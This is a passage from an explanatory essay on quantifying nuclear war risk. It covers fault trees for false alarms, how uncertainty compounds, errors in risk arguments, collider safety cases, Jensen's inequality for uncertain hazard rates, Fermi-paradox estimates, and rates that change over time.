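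Hellman calls his annual rate of 0.02% to 0.5% a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war except a crisis like the Cuban one. That holds only if his inputs for such a crisis aren't too high. Even at this rate, he calculates, the risk to an individual equals that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure a year.

If major crises come once every 50 years, as in his chain, Gross's 2% annual rate would require every one of them to end in nuclear war, unless such crises are more frequent now or most of the danger comes from other sources.

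### False alarms between the United States and Russia

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for wars in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

American officers assess a possible attack in stages. A warning from one type of sensor, satellite or radar, leads to a Missile Display Conference. If the other type confirms it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference, where the president must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles could disrupt a response. Each year from 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that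 reached the president. They count one Russian equivalent, in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine.

The calculation assumes that Russian procedures are similar and that the alarm rates of 1977–1983 still apply. It uses Hellman's estimate of the chance of a US–Russian crisis, which is most likely 2% a year and at most 6%, and assumes that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, an unresolved warning from only one type of sensor can reach the president.

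There is almost no data for estimating the chance that a leader launches. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues have one case, the Norwegian rocket, which did not lead to a launch. They apply Laplace's rule to it and get an average chance of one in three. For crises they have no cases, so the rule gives an average of one in two. These are very high chances for a decision to start a nuclear war, and they come from a way of expressing ignorance rather than from evidence about how leaders think.

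Because most of the inputs are ranges, the researchers used a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges and calculated the annual probability for each. They ran the simulation once assuming that leaders might launch at any time, and once assuming that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis.

| Annual probability | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
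|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |

A rough calculation with average values shows why calm periods contribute about 1% a year. The two countries together have about 1.7 confirmed alarms a year, or 63 over the 37 years the model covers. If none of the 63 had reached a leader, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 65 chance of doing so. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the one-in-three chance of a launch gives 0.9% a year. Fewer false alarms would lower this rate less than proportionally, because there would also be less evidence that officers stop them in time. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect in the full model.

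The mean equals Gross's 2% but gives his estimate little support. It covers one route to war between two of the nine nuclear powers, so if it were right, the total rate would have to be above 2%. The top of its 90% interval is also 350 times the bottom. The 0.9% median does not confirm Hellman's overall estimate of 1% either, since the model uses his crisis rate. The researchers advise readers to give the specific values less weight than the ranges. They suspect that some of their inputs are too high, while the routes they left out make the total too low.

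They also checked the result against the 37 years without such a war, a record that would count against a mean above 8% a year. The model passes this check, but almost any other model would too.

The calculation is more useful for finding out what drives the risk. The most influential inputs were the time leaders have to decide, the number of confirmed alarms a year, the chance that leaders launch, and whether the apparent missiles come from land or from a submarine. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast can leave leaders effectively no time to decide. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's shores, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, or to 0.3% if both did. The chance of mistaking a terrorist's nuclear explosion for an attack by the other country had little effect on the result, although it was among the most uncertain inputs.

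The effect of moving the submarines is easier to believe than the 0.9%. If the chance of launching on a false alarm is a tenth of what the model assumes, all three medians fall to about a tenth of their values, but both countries moving their submarines still removes two thirds of the risk.

### Fourteen routes to war

Baum and colleagues tried to draw a tree that covers every route to nuclear war, with 14 scenarios on two main branches. In six scenarios, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. That threat can come from a conventional war it is fighting, such as the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, from a proxy war, such as the Korean War, or from a crisis without fighting. In each case, the escalation can be intentional or inadvertent. In the other eight scenarios, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear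 attack, because of a false alarm or because a nuclear weapon has gone off through an accident, an unauthorised act or terrorism.

The total rate is the sum of the two branches:

λ(war) = λ(threats) × P(first strike after a threat) + λ(false beliefs) × P(launch after a false belief)

Baum and colleagues give no values for these terms, because they think estimates would involve considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong. The tree is still a useful check on narrower models. Hellman's chain covers part of one branch, and Barrett and colleagues' model covers part of the other for a single pair of countries. Neither includes a war that starts between India and Pakistan.

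In a crisis all four terms rise at once. There are more threats, leaders are readier to strike first, some kinds of false alarm become more common, and leaders are more likely to believe them. An analyst who multiplies long-run averages misses this. Suppose the world is in crisis 5% of the time. In calm periods there is one false alarm a year, with a 0.01% chance of leading to a launch. In crises false alarms occur at a rate of ten a year, each with a 1% chance. Calculating the two periods separately and adding them gives 0.51% a year. Multiplying the average alarm rate by the average launch chance gives 0.09%, almost six times too low.

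Barrett and colleagues avoid much of this error by treating calm and crisis separately. *Bayesian networks* extend fault trees by recording how the chance of each event depends on others, so they can handle such links in more detail. But Beard and colleagues point out that when evidence is sparse, the results depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with.

### How ranges multiply

Uncertainty in the steps adds up quickly. Suppose a chain has three steps and someone knows each to within a factor of three:

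| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers a year | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Chance that a trigger becomes a crisis | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that a crisis becomes a nuclear war | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Annual rate of war | 0.007% | 0.18% | 4.9% |

Even if someone considers each of the three steps carefully and is never off by more than a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in either direction. The highest possible rate is therefore 729 times the lowest. Over a century, the lowest rate gives a risk of 0.7% and the highest gives 99%.

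The extremes are unlikely, however, because all three steps would have to be wrong in the same direction. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges overstates the uncertainty for this reason. If the errors are independent and each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the product extends a factor of 3^√3, or 6.7, each way from the central estimate, which in the example gives 0.03% to 1.2% a year.

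Errors in guesses about nuclear war are probably correlated. A person who thinks leaders are reckless will give high estimates both of the chance that they get into a crisis and of the chance that they use a weapon in it. The realistic uncertainty is between a factor of 6.7 and a factor of 27, and a simulation that draws every input independently will tend to underestimate it.

### What a chain adds to a guess

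The main advantage of a chain over a bare 2% is that readers can see the assumptions. Someone who rejects Hellman's treatment of Bundy can restore the 1% and recalculate, and someone who thinks no president would launch on a warning in peacetime can use Barrett and colleagues' results for crises alone. A chain also lets readers compare remedies, and drawing it may reveal a route nobody had considered.

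A chain of causes doesn't supply data for its late steps. Engineers can test hundreds of valves to find out how often they stick, then combine the results into a failure rate for a reactor that has never melted down, but nobody can run hundreds of missile crises. In both models, the data stop just before the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and the analysts have to guess the rest, much as Gross does.

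Hellman asked the scientific community in 2008 for in-depth studies to replace his preliminary one. Congress later had the US National Academies examine methods for analysing the risk of nuclear war, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory carried out a book-length study. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Scouras compares risk models of this kind with historical case studies, expert judgement and the theory of complex systems. He finds that each contributes something but none is a "silver bullet", and recommends combining them.

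### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

Ranges on the inputs don't allow for a missing route, a false assumption or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

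P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given".

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula, the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

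To show that 1 in 1,000 is not too pessimistic, Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often careful work contains errors:

- Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best.
- Hospitals get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases when they give patients drugs.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors.

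None of these rates quite measures the chance that a risk calculation is seriously wrong. Many rounding errors don't change the conclusion, and a team of physicists has more time to check its work than a nurse on a ward. But many serious errors never lead to a retraction. A one in 1,000 chance of serious error seems fair for a good argument and optimistic for one with many steps.

Ord and colleagues say an estimate can be wrong because of its theory, the model built from that theory, or the calculation. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactive heating because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. In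 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

All three can affect models of nuclear war, which rest on far less theory than bomb designers had in 1954. The designers also discovered their mistake as soon as the bomb went off, whereas a mistake in Barrett and colleagues' launch probabilities could go unnoticed for decades.

### The collider cases

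Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that colliders could produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touch into more strangelets. A 1999 analysis by Arnon Dar and colleagues put this risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, based on the survival of stars despite natural cosmic-ray collisions. The argument takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated limit on the risk.

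Earlier analyses of the risk from RHIC ignored survivorship bias, an error that Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out only after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and arrived at an even lower risk.

The physicist Adrian Kent found a different kind of mistake, in how the scientists interpreted their results. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that Dar and colleagues' limit was 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years, and that they took this to mean it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. At that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years, or 50 million decades, would be 63%. A second group, led by Wit Busza, at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them.

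Kent also multiplied the limits by the number of people at risk. With six billion people on Earth, a risk limit of 1 in 50 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Busza's most cautious revised limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. He stresses that these are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero.

Sometimes a number has no calculation behind it. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of it igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no such figure in the wartime analysis, which argued on physical grounds that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up.

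For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main fear was black holes. The safety analysis was better designed, because it used three arguments, each covering cases in which the one before it fails. Any black holes the collider made would be so small that they should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic-ray evidence could then be used to rule out danger. If they are both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

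Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought more work was necessary. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments this good is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it was.

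That last figure is the weakest part of the case, because a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. Someone who would have put the risk at one in a billion before reading any safety report can return to roughly that figure after learning the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this for an act like dropping a pencil, because it couldn't plausibly destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They think colliders are different because physicists had described possible mechanisms for a catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore about how much probability to assign to a speculative mechanism before anyone has examined it, which the formula can't determine.

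### What the formula does to a high estimate

For a one-in-a-billion estimate, almost any doubt about the argument raises the result, since nearly every alternative is higher. Estimates of nuclear war are not in that position. Suppose someone gives Barrett and colleagues' model, with its mean of 2% a year, a one-half chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the rate at 0.3%:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 1.15%

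Doubt about the model has lowered the estimate by almost half. If the person would put the rate at 5% without the model, the same doubt would raise the estimate to 3.5%. Doubt moves the estimate towards the rate one would believe without the model, so that rate needs as much justification as the model does. The 81 years without a nuclear war suggest a rate of something like 0.6% to 1.2% a year, and using that as the fallback would give an estimate of 1.3% to 1.6%.

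The estimated chance that a nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe is so small that allowing for an error in the reasoning can raise it. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the risk at 0.01% over a century. If there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is unsound, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is about 0.02%, twice the original figure.

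## What follows when the rate is uncertain

Gross compounds his 2% annual rate as if it were exact. Someone who doubts the rate can estimate the risk over a century in two ways. They can average the rates they consider possible and calculate the risk from that average, which gives a *plug-in figure*. Or they can calculate the risk at each possible rate and average the results, giving more weight to likelier rates, which gives an *averaged figure*. Over long periods, the averaged figure can be much lower.

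### Three possible rates

Suppose someone thinks the hazard rate of nuclear war is 0.2%, 1% or 4.8% a year and will stay constant. After allowing for the 81 years without a nuclear war, they consider the three rates equally likely today. Their average rate is 2%, the same as Gross's.

| Hazard rate | 10 years | 35 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 18.1% | 33.0% |
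| 1% | 9.5% | 29.5% | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| 4.8% | 38.1% | 81.4% | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| Averaged figure | 16.5% | 39.2% | 60.2% | 73.1% |
| Plug-in figure at 2% | 18.1% | 50.3% | 86.5% | 98.2% |

Averaged over the three rates, the risk of a nuclear war within a century is about 60%, compared with about 86% at a known rate of 2% (87% if compounded year by year, as before). The difference is proportionally larger for the chance of 200 years without a nuclear war, which is 27% when averaged over the three rates and 1.8% at a known rate of 2%.

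With the average rate still at 2%, uncertainty also raises the median waiting time from 35 years to 59. The mean rises from 50 years to 207, mostly because the mean wait at 0.2% a year is 500 years.

### Why the averaged figure is lower

At a known annual rate of 2%, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 13.5%. If the rate is really 0.2%, that chance is 68 percentage points higher, and if the rate is 1%, it is 23 points higher. If the rate is 4.8%, the chance is only 13 points lower, because it can't fall below zero. The possible gains are much larger than the possible loss, so averaging over these three rates raises the chance to 40%.

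In mathematical terms, survival is a *convex* function of the rate. Its graph falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. *Jensen's inequality* states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Writing E for the average over the possible rates,

E[e^(−λT)] ≥ e^(−E[λ]·T)

The two sides are equal only if there is no doubt about the rate. For moderate uncertainty the gap between them is roughly

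½ · s² · T² · e^(−mT)

where m is the average rate and s is the standard deviation of the possible rates, here also about 2 percentage points. The formula gives a gap of 1.6 points over ten years and 27 points over a century, close to the true gaps of 1.6 and 26. Because of the T², doubt about the rate hardly affects a ten-year forecast but can transform a century one.

### A continuous range of rates

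In practice the rate could take any value, and the gamma distribution introduced earlier allows for this. For its weights, λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), to add up to 100%, they need a constant proportional to b^a. As before, multiplying them by e^(−λT) turns b into b + T, and the ratio of the old constant to the new one is the averaged survival probability:

S(T) = (b / (b + T))^a

Someone who relies almost entirely on the record has b = 81, the number of years without a nuclear war. Setting a to 0.5 or 1 then gives average rates close to those from the Jeffreys prior and Laplace's rule. The last three rows of the table are for the three people who started with an average of 2% a year, held with different degrees of confidence, and then updated on the record.

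| a | b | Average rate | Averaged risk, next 80 years | Plug-in risk, next 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 0.62% | 29% | 39% |
| 1 | 81 | 1.23% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 106 | 0.47% | 25% | 31% |
| 1 | 131 | 0.76% | 38% | 46% |
| 4 | 281 | 1.42% | 63% | 68% |

The gap is smallest in the last row, where the person is surest of the rate. Based on the record alone, the risk over a lifetime is between 29% and 50%, depending on the choice of a. That is still high, but well below the 80% that follows from a known rate of 2% a year.

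### Whether the 2% is a mean or a median

By Jensen's inequality, the plug-in figure is too high if the rate plugged in is the mean of the possible rates. A consistent person asked for the chance of a nuclear war next year should give very nearly that mean, because next year's chance is the average over the possible rates. But people asked for an annual rate may well give the middle of the range they find plausible, which is closer to a median.

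When a few high rates stretch the range upwards, the median (1% in the example) is lower than the mean. Using the median gives a ten-year risk of 9.5%, while averaging the risk across the possible rates gives 16.5%, so using the median understates the risk by more than two fifths. The understatement shrinks over longer periods and disappears after about 84 years. Over a century, using the median slightly overstates the risk, at 63% instead of 60%.

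Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms has a median of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, so two people could quote rates from the same simulation that differ by a factor of two. Hellman's 1% is midway between his bounds in orders of magnitude, so it is also a middle value, like the median. Anyone who treats it as a mean will probably underestimate the risk for the next decade.

It isn't clear whether Gross's 2% is a median or a mean. He told Ghose that the true figure "might be more", which suggests a median or even a low estimate. If 2% is his median and his uncertainty has the same spread as in the example, the possible rates are 0.4%, 2% and 9.6%, with an average of 4%. The risk is then 28% over ten years and 73% over a century, compared with 18% and 86% at a fixed rate of 2%. The median wait is 30 years, so his 35 years would be slightly too long. If 2% is his mean, the median wait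 is 59 years and his 35 years is much too short.

### Why the effective rate falls

The *effective rate* is the annual risk a person should expect at a given date if no nuclear war has happened by then. In the example, it starts at 2% and falls with every year that passes safely.

| Further years without a nuclear war | Chance the rate is 0.2% | Chance it is 1% | Chance it is 4.8% | Effective rate |
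|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 39% | 36% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 35 | 51% | 39% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 83% | 17% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Each world's annual rate stays constant in this calculation. Suppose there are 3,000 copies of the world, 1,000 at each rate. After a century, about 819 of the low-rate worlds, 368 of the middle-rate worlds and eight of the high-rate worlds have had no war. Someone in one of these remaining worlds is probably in a low-rate one, and the average rate among them is about 0.5%. The plug-in calculation is wrong because it applies 2% a year for the whole century, even though anyone still there at the end would have good evidence that the rate was lower.

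In the gamma case, the effective rate after t more safe years is a/(b + t), so with b = 81 it would take another 81 quiet years to halve it. If a is 1, the median further wait is b years, so a person who relies only on the record should give nuclear peace an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. This resembles *Lindy's law*, the observed pattern that things that don't wear out, such as technologies, have a longer future ahead of them the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signals from alien technology, shows that if average remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law, with a long tail of very old survivors. The gamma formula gives much the same pattern. If a is 1 or less, its tail is so long that the mean waiting time is infinite, because rates close to zero carry so much weight, so it is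 better not to quote a mean wait when the rate is this uncertain.

Statisticians have known the effect for decades from studying machine failures. In Frank Proschan's 1963 example, which became the standard one, every machine fails at a constant rate, but the rates differ between machines, so the failure rate of the whole group falls over time. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, notes that some people see this as a paradox and explains that reliable machines make up a growing share of those still running.

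Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, find the same pattern in human populations. Released prisoners reoffend less often the longer they have been out, and this can happen even if no individual changes. Suppose that 80% are incorrigible, with a constant hazard of 6% per unit of time, and 20% are reformed, with a constant hazard of 1%. The group's rate starts at 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 75 units of time, because the incorrigible ones have gone back to prison. Vaupel and Yashin caution that mistaking such group patterns for changes in individuals can lead to bad policy.

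People could make the same mistake about nuclear war. In 2126, after a century of peace, they might credit diplomacy or deterrence for an effective rate of 0.5%, when the rate had been low all along. The danger itself could also have changed during that century. Vaupel and Yashin describe a group whose overall rate falls at first, although the hazard for half its members rises steadily.

Different prisoners have different rates, whereas the three rates for nuclear war are competing beliefs about one world. A century without nuclear war would make the low rates more credible, but it would not change the true rate, which would still be 4.8% if it was 4.8% before.

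### The same result for rewards and interest rates

Animals and people also face risks of unknown size when they wait for a reward. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of an animal that stores food which others may steal. If the chance of theft per day is known and constant, the value of the store should fall exponentially with the delay. In experiments, people's preferences don't follow this curve. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, observes that people treat delayed rewards as if the hazard fell with the length of the delay, and shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce this pattern. For one natural spread of hazard rates, the averaged survival chance is exactly

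1 / (1 + kt)

which is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = 1/k.

Economists have a similar problem with interest rates. At an interest rate of r, a dollar t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, the same formula as for survival, but nobody knows the right rate for the next few centuries. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues for averaging the discount factors e^(−rt) rather than the rates. The effective discount rate then falls steadily as t grows, towards the lowest rate considered possible.

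Weitzman also shows that the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, each weighted by its current credibility. In the nuclear example, the effective rate falls by 0.04 percentage points a year at the start and by about 0.003 points a year after a century, when the 4.8% rate has almost no credibility left.

In a later paper, *Gamma discounting* (2001), Weitzman used the opinions of 2,160 economists in a numerical example. Even if each economist believes in a constant discount rate, the wide spread of their opinions makes the effective rate decline over time.

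Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, reports that Britain, France and Norway use this rule to evaluate long-term policies, but objects that no standard account of social preferences supports it in general. The problem is that an extra dollar matters more in a poor future than in a rich one, so averaging discount factors can misjudge what a project is worth. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, weighted each scenario's probability by the value of extra consumption in it. Estimating the chance of nuclear war doesn't require this adjustment, because a basic rule of probability gives the overall risk as the average of the risks at each possible rate, weighted by the probability of that rate.

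Another condition does carry over. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper that draws on two centuries of American interest rates, stresses that the rate must be persistent as well as uncertain. To see why this matters for nuclear war, suppose that each year fate drew one of the three rates afresh. Every year would then carry about a 2% risk whatever had happened before, and a safe year would teach nobody anything about the next. The century risk depends on how long each draw lasts:

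- one year: 86%
- ten years: 84%
- fifty years: 71%
- the whole century: 60%

The averaged figure of 60% is right only if the doubt concerns something lasting, such as how reliable deterrence is. Doubt about who will lead the nuclear powers in the 2060s lowers the century risk much less, because those leaders will affect the rate for only part of the century. People are unsure about both, so the right figure for this example is probably between 60% and 86%.

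### The Fermi paradox

Gross takes the lack of contact with other civilisations, known as the Fermi paradox, as a sign that they have killed themselves. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from calculating with single best guesses. Their paper is the best-known case in which replacing such guesses with full ranges of values overturns a conclusion.

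The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, as a product of seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The factors are the yearly rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the fractions of those planets that develop life and then intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. People usually enter one guess for each factor and often get a large N. The chance that the galaxy is empty is about e^(−N), which is tiny if N is known to be large.

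The chance of an empty galaxy has the same form as e^(−λT), so Jensen's inequality applies. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with nine made-up factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it is empty would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew the factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but it comes from a minority of cases with a great many of them.

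They then put ranges on the real factors. The range for how readily life begins was by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of civilisations, N, was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and there was a 52% chance that N was below one. They also recombined other researchers' published guesses for each factor, which gave a 30% chance that N was below one. On either calculation, it is not very surprising that we see no other civilisations.

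The paper bears on Gross's argument. Finding no aliens should lower one's estimate of every factor, but it lowers the most uncertain ones far more. The median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on what counts as evidence of absence, while the median lifetime of a civilisation at most roughly halves. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that finding no aliens is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out, and that pessimism based on it is unfounded.

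They also object that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, since even a 99% failure rate would leave too many civilisations. A known rate of 2% a year would be high enough if every nuclear war were fatal, because only about one civilisation in 500 million would last 1,000 years. But if a third of civilisations faced each of the three rates in the example, about one in 22 would last that long. Gross's answer to Fermi therefore works only if nearly every civilisation in the galaxy faces a high rate, a much stronger claim than his estimate for the Earth.

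The weak point of the paper is its range for the origin of life, which its authors acknowledge involves their own judgement. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic published value, that range alone leaves a 41% chance that N is below one. They also say that their conclusion about humanity's future would change if the uncertainty about the earlier factors covered less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming detectable were highly uncertain. A biologist who thinks that life starts easily could reject the 52%, but it is harder to defend the claim that anyone knows how often life begins to within a few orders of magnitude. The criticism of the plug-in figure is therefore more convincing than the figure that replaces it.

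### How much depends on the lowest rates

The same criticism applies to the nuclear example, whose three rates are invented. Other sets of three equally likely rates also average 2% but give quite different risks over a century.

| Possible rates | Averaged risk, 10 years | Averaged risk, 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3% | 17.9% | 81.6% |
| 0.2%, 1%, 4.8% | 16.5% | 60.2% |
| 0.02%, 0.1%, 5.88% | 15.2% | 37.1% |

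Someone free to choose the range of rates could keep the average at 2% and get almost any century risk below 86%. The lowest rates matter most in the long run, as in Weitzman's result, and there is the least evidence about them. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is 85% at 0.2% a year and 98% at 0.02%, so the record favours the lower rate by only 1.16 to 1. Whether to include 0.02% is a matter of judgement, and including it can change the century risk by tens of percentage points.

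This is a good reason to distrust any precise averaged figure for a century. The plug-in figure also depends on an assumed range, because it treats the rate as known exactly, which nobody who has estimated the risk of nuclear war could defend. The ten-year risk varies much less, staying between 15% and 18% for all three ranges.

### Where the danger is concentrated

An average can also hide how much of the risk comes from the high rates. In the example, the 4.8% rate accounts for 77% of the averaged ten-year risk and 55% of the averaged century risk. Someone told only that the century risk is 60% wouldn't know that it is 18% if the lowest rate is right and 99% if the highest is.

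Halving the annual rate for the next ten years would prevent a nuclear war in about 17 of every 100 worlds if the rate is 4.8%, but in only one of every 100 if it is 0.2%. An expensive measure might be clearly worth its cost at the higher rate and doubtful at the lower one, so it is valuable to find out which rate we face.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, makes this argument about the risk that an AI system beyond human control permanently disempowers humanity. He applies the Fermi paper's method to six steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, taking their probabilities from a survey of 42 people. He concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and recommends spending much more on finding out whether we do.

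The recommendation is sensible, but Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is questionable. Multiplying the survey's average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. If the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the average risk is 18.7% however uncertain each step is. Bates gets 1.6% by using a geometric mean, which low values pull down strongly. For the three nuclear rates, the geometric mean is 0.99%, about half the ordinary average. In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds has any meaning as a probability.

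Uncertainty about a risk doesn't change the fair odds for a bet on a single event if the average risk stays the same. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, the fair odds are those of a 20% risk, although the geometric mean is about 6%. Uncertainty does change the answer in the Fermi paper and the century calculation, because the chance of an empty galaxy and the chance of a safe century are nonlinear functions of the uncertain quantity. Bates's chain gives the probability he wants directly, so uncertainty about its steps doesn't change the average result if the steps are independent.

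## What follows when the rate changes over time

If we compound one rate over a century, we assume that the 2120s will be as dangerous as today. Gross hopes the rate will be much lower by then, and other people fear it will be higher. The fall in the effective rate comes only from learning, so a real change in the danger has to go into the formula separately.

If λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the survival probability is

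S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

The integral is the area under the graph of the rate, or roughly the sum of the yearly rates. The chance of reaching year T without a war depends only on this total. Ten years at 2% followed by 90 years at zero add up to 0.2, and so do 100 years at 0.2%, so the century risk is 18% either way. The timing still matters to someone who will live through only part of the century.

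### Four paths from the same 2%

| Path of the hazard rate | 10 years | 35 years | 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 50% | 86% | 35 years |
| Halves every 20 years | 16% | 33% | 43% | none |
| Falls to 0.1% after ten years | 18% | 20% | 25% | 503 years |
| Grows by 1% of its value a year | 19% | 57% | 97% | 30 years |

All four paths start from Gross's estimate of this year's risk, and they give nearly the same risk over ten years. Over a century, the risk ranges from 25% to 97%. Constant rates would have to range from 0.29% to 3.4% a year, a factor of nearly 12, to produce the same spread. How the rate changes over time therefore probably matters more than whether it is 1% or 2% today.

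If the rate halves every 20 years, the accumulated rate never exceeds 0.58. An even chance of nuclear war requires 0.69, so there is no median waiting time. The chance that a nuclear war ever happens is 44%.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) proved in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the annual probability of war falls by a constant proportion each year, the probability that war ever occurs stays below 1, whatever the starting value. That probability goes to 1 if there is no reduction, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, because the annual probability then levels off above zero.

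If the annual risk of nuclear war started at 2% and halved every year, it would never reach zero, but the yearly risks would add up to only 4% (2% + 1% + 0.5% and so on), so the war would probably never come. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* attributes the opposite conclusion to advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons. They say that the odds will turn against us sooner or later, since even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. Halving the risk every year is far beyond what anyone expects.

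### Years of crisis

The rate can also jump up and down as crises come and go. Suppose the annual probability in year i is Pᵢ, which varies by chance around an average of p. If each year's conditions are independent of every other year's, the chance of T years without a war is

E[(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_T)] = E[1 − P₁] × E[1 − P₂] × … × E[1 − P_T]

= (1 − p)^T

The first line holds because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The second holds because each factor averages 1 − p. Year-to-year variation in the risk therefore doesn't change the century figure if the average stays the same. If a single draw instead sets the annual risk for the whole century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is E[(1 − P)^T], which is larger than (1 − p)^T by Jensen's inequality.

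For example, suppose that the risk is 0.5% in a quiet year and 15.5% in a crisis year, and that one year in ten is a crisis year. The average is 2%. The century risk depends on how long conditions last:

- fate draws each year separately: 87%
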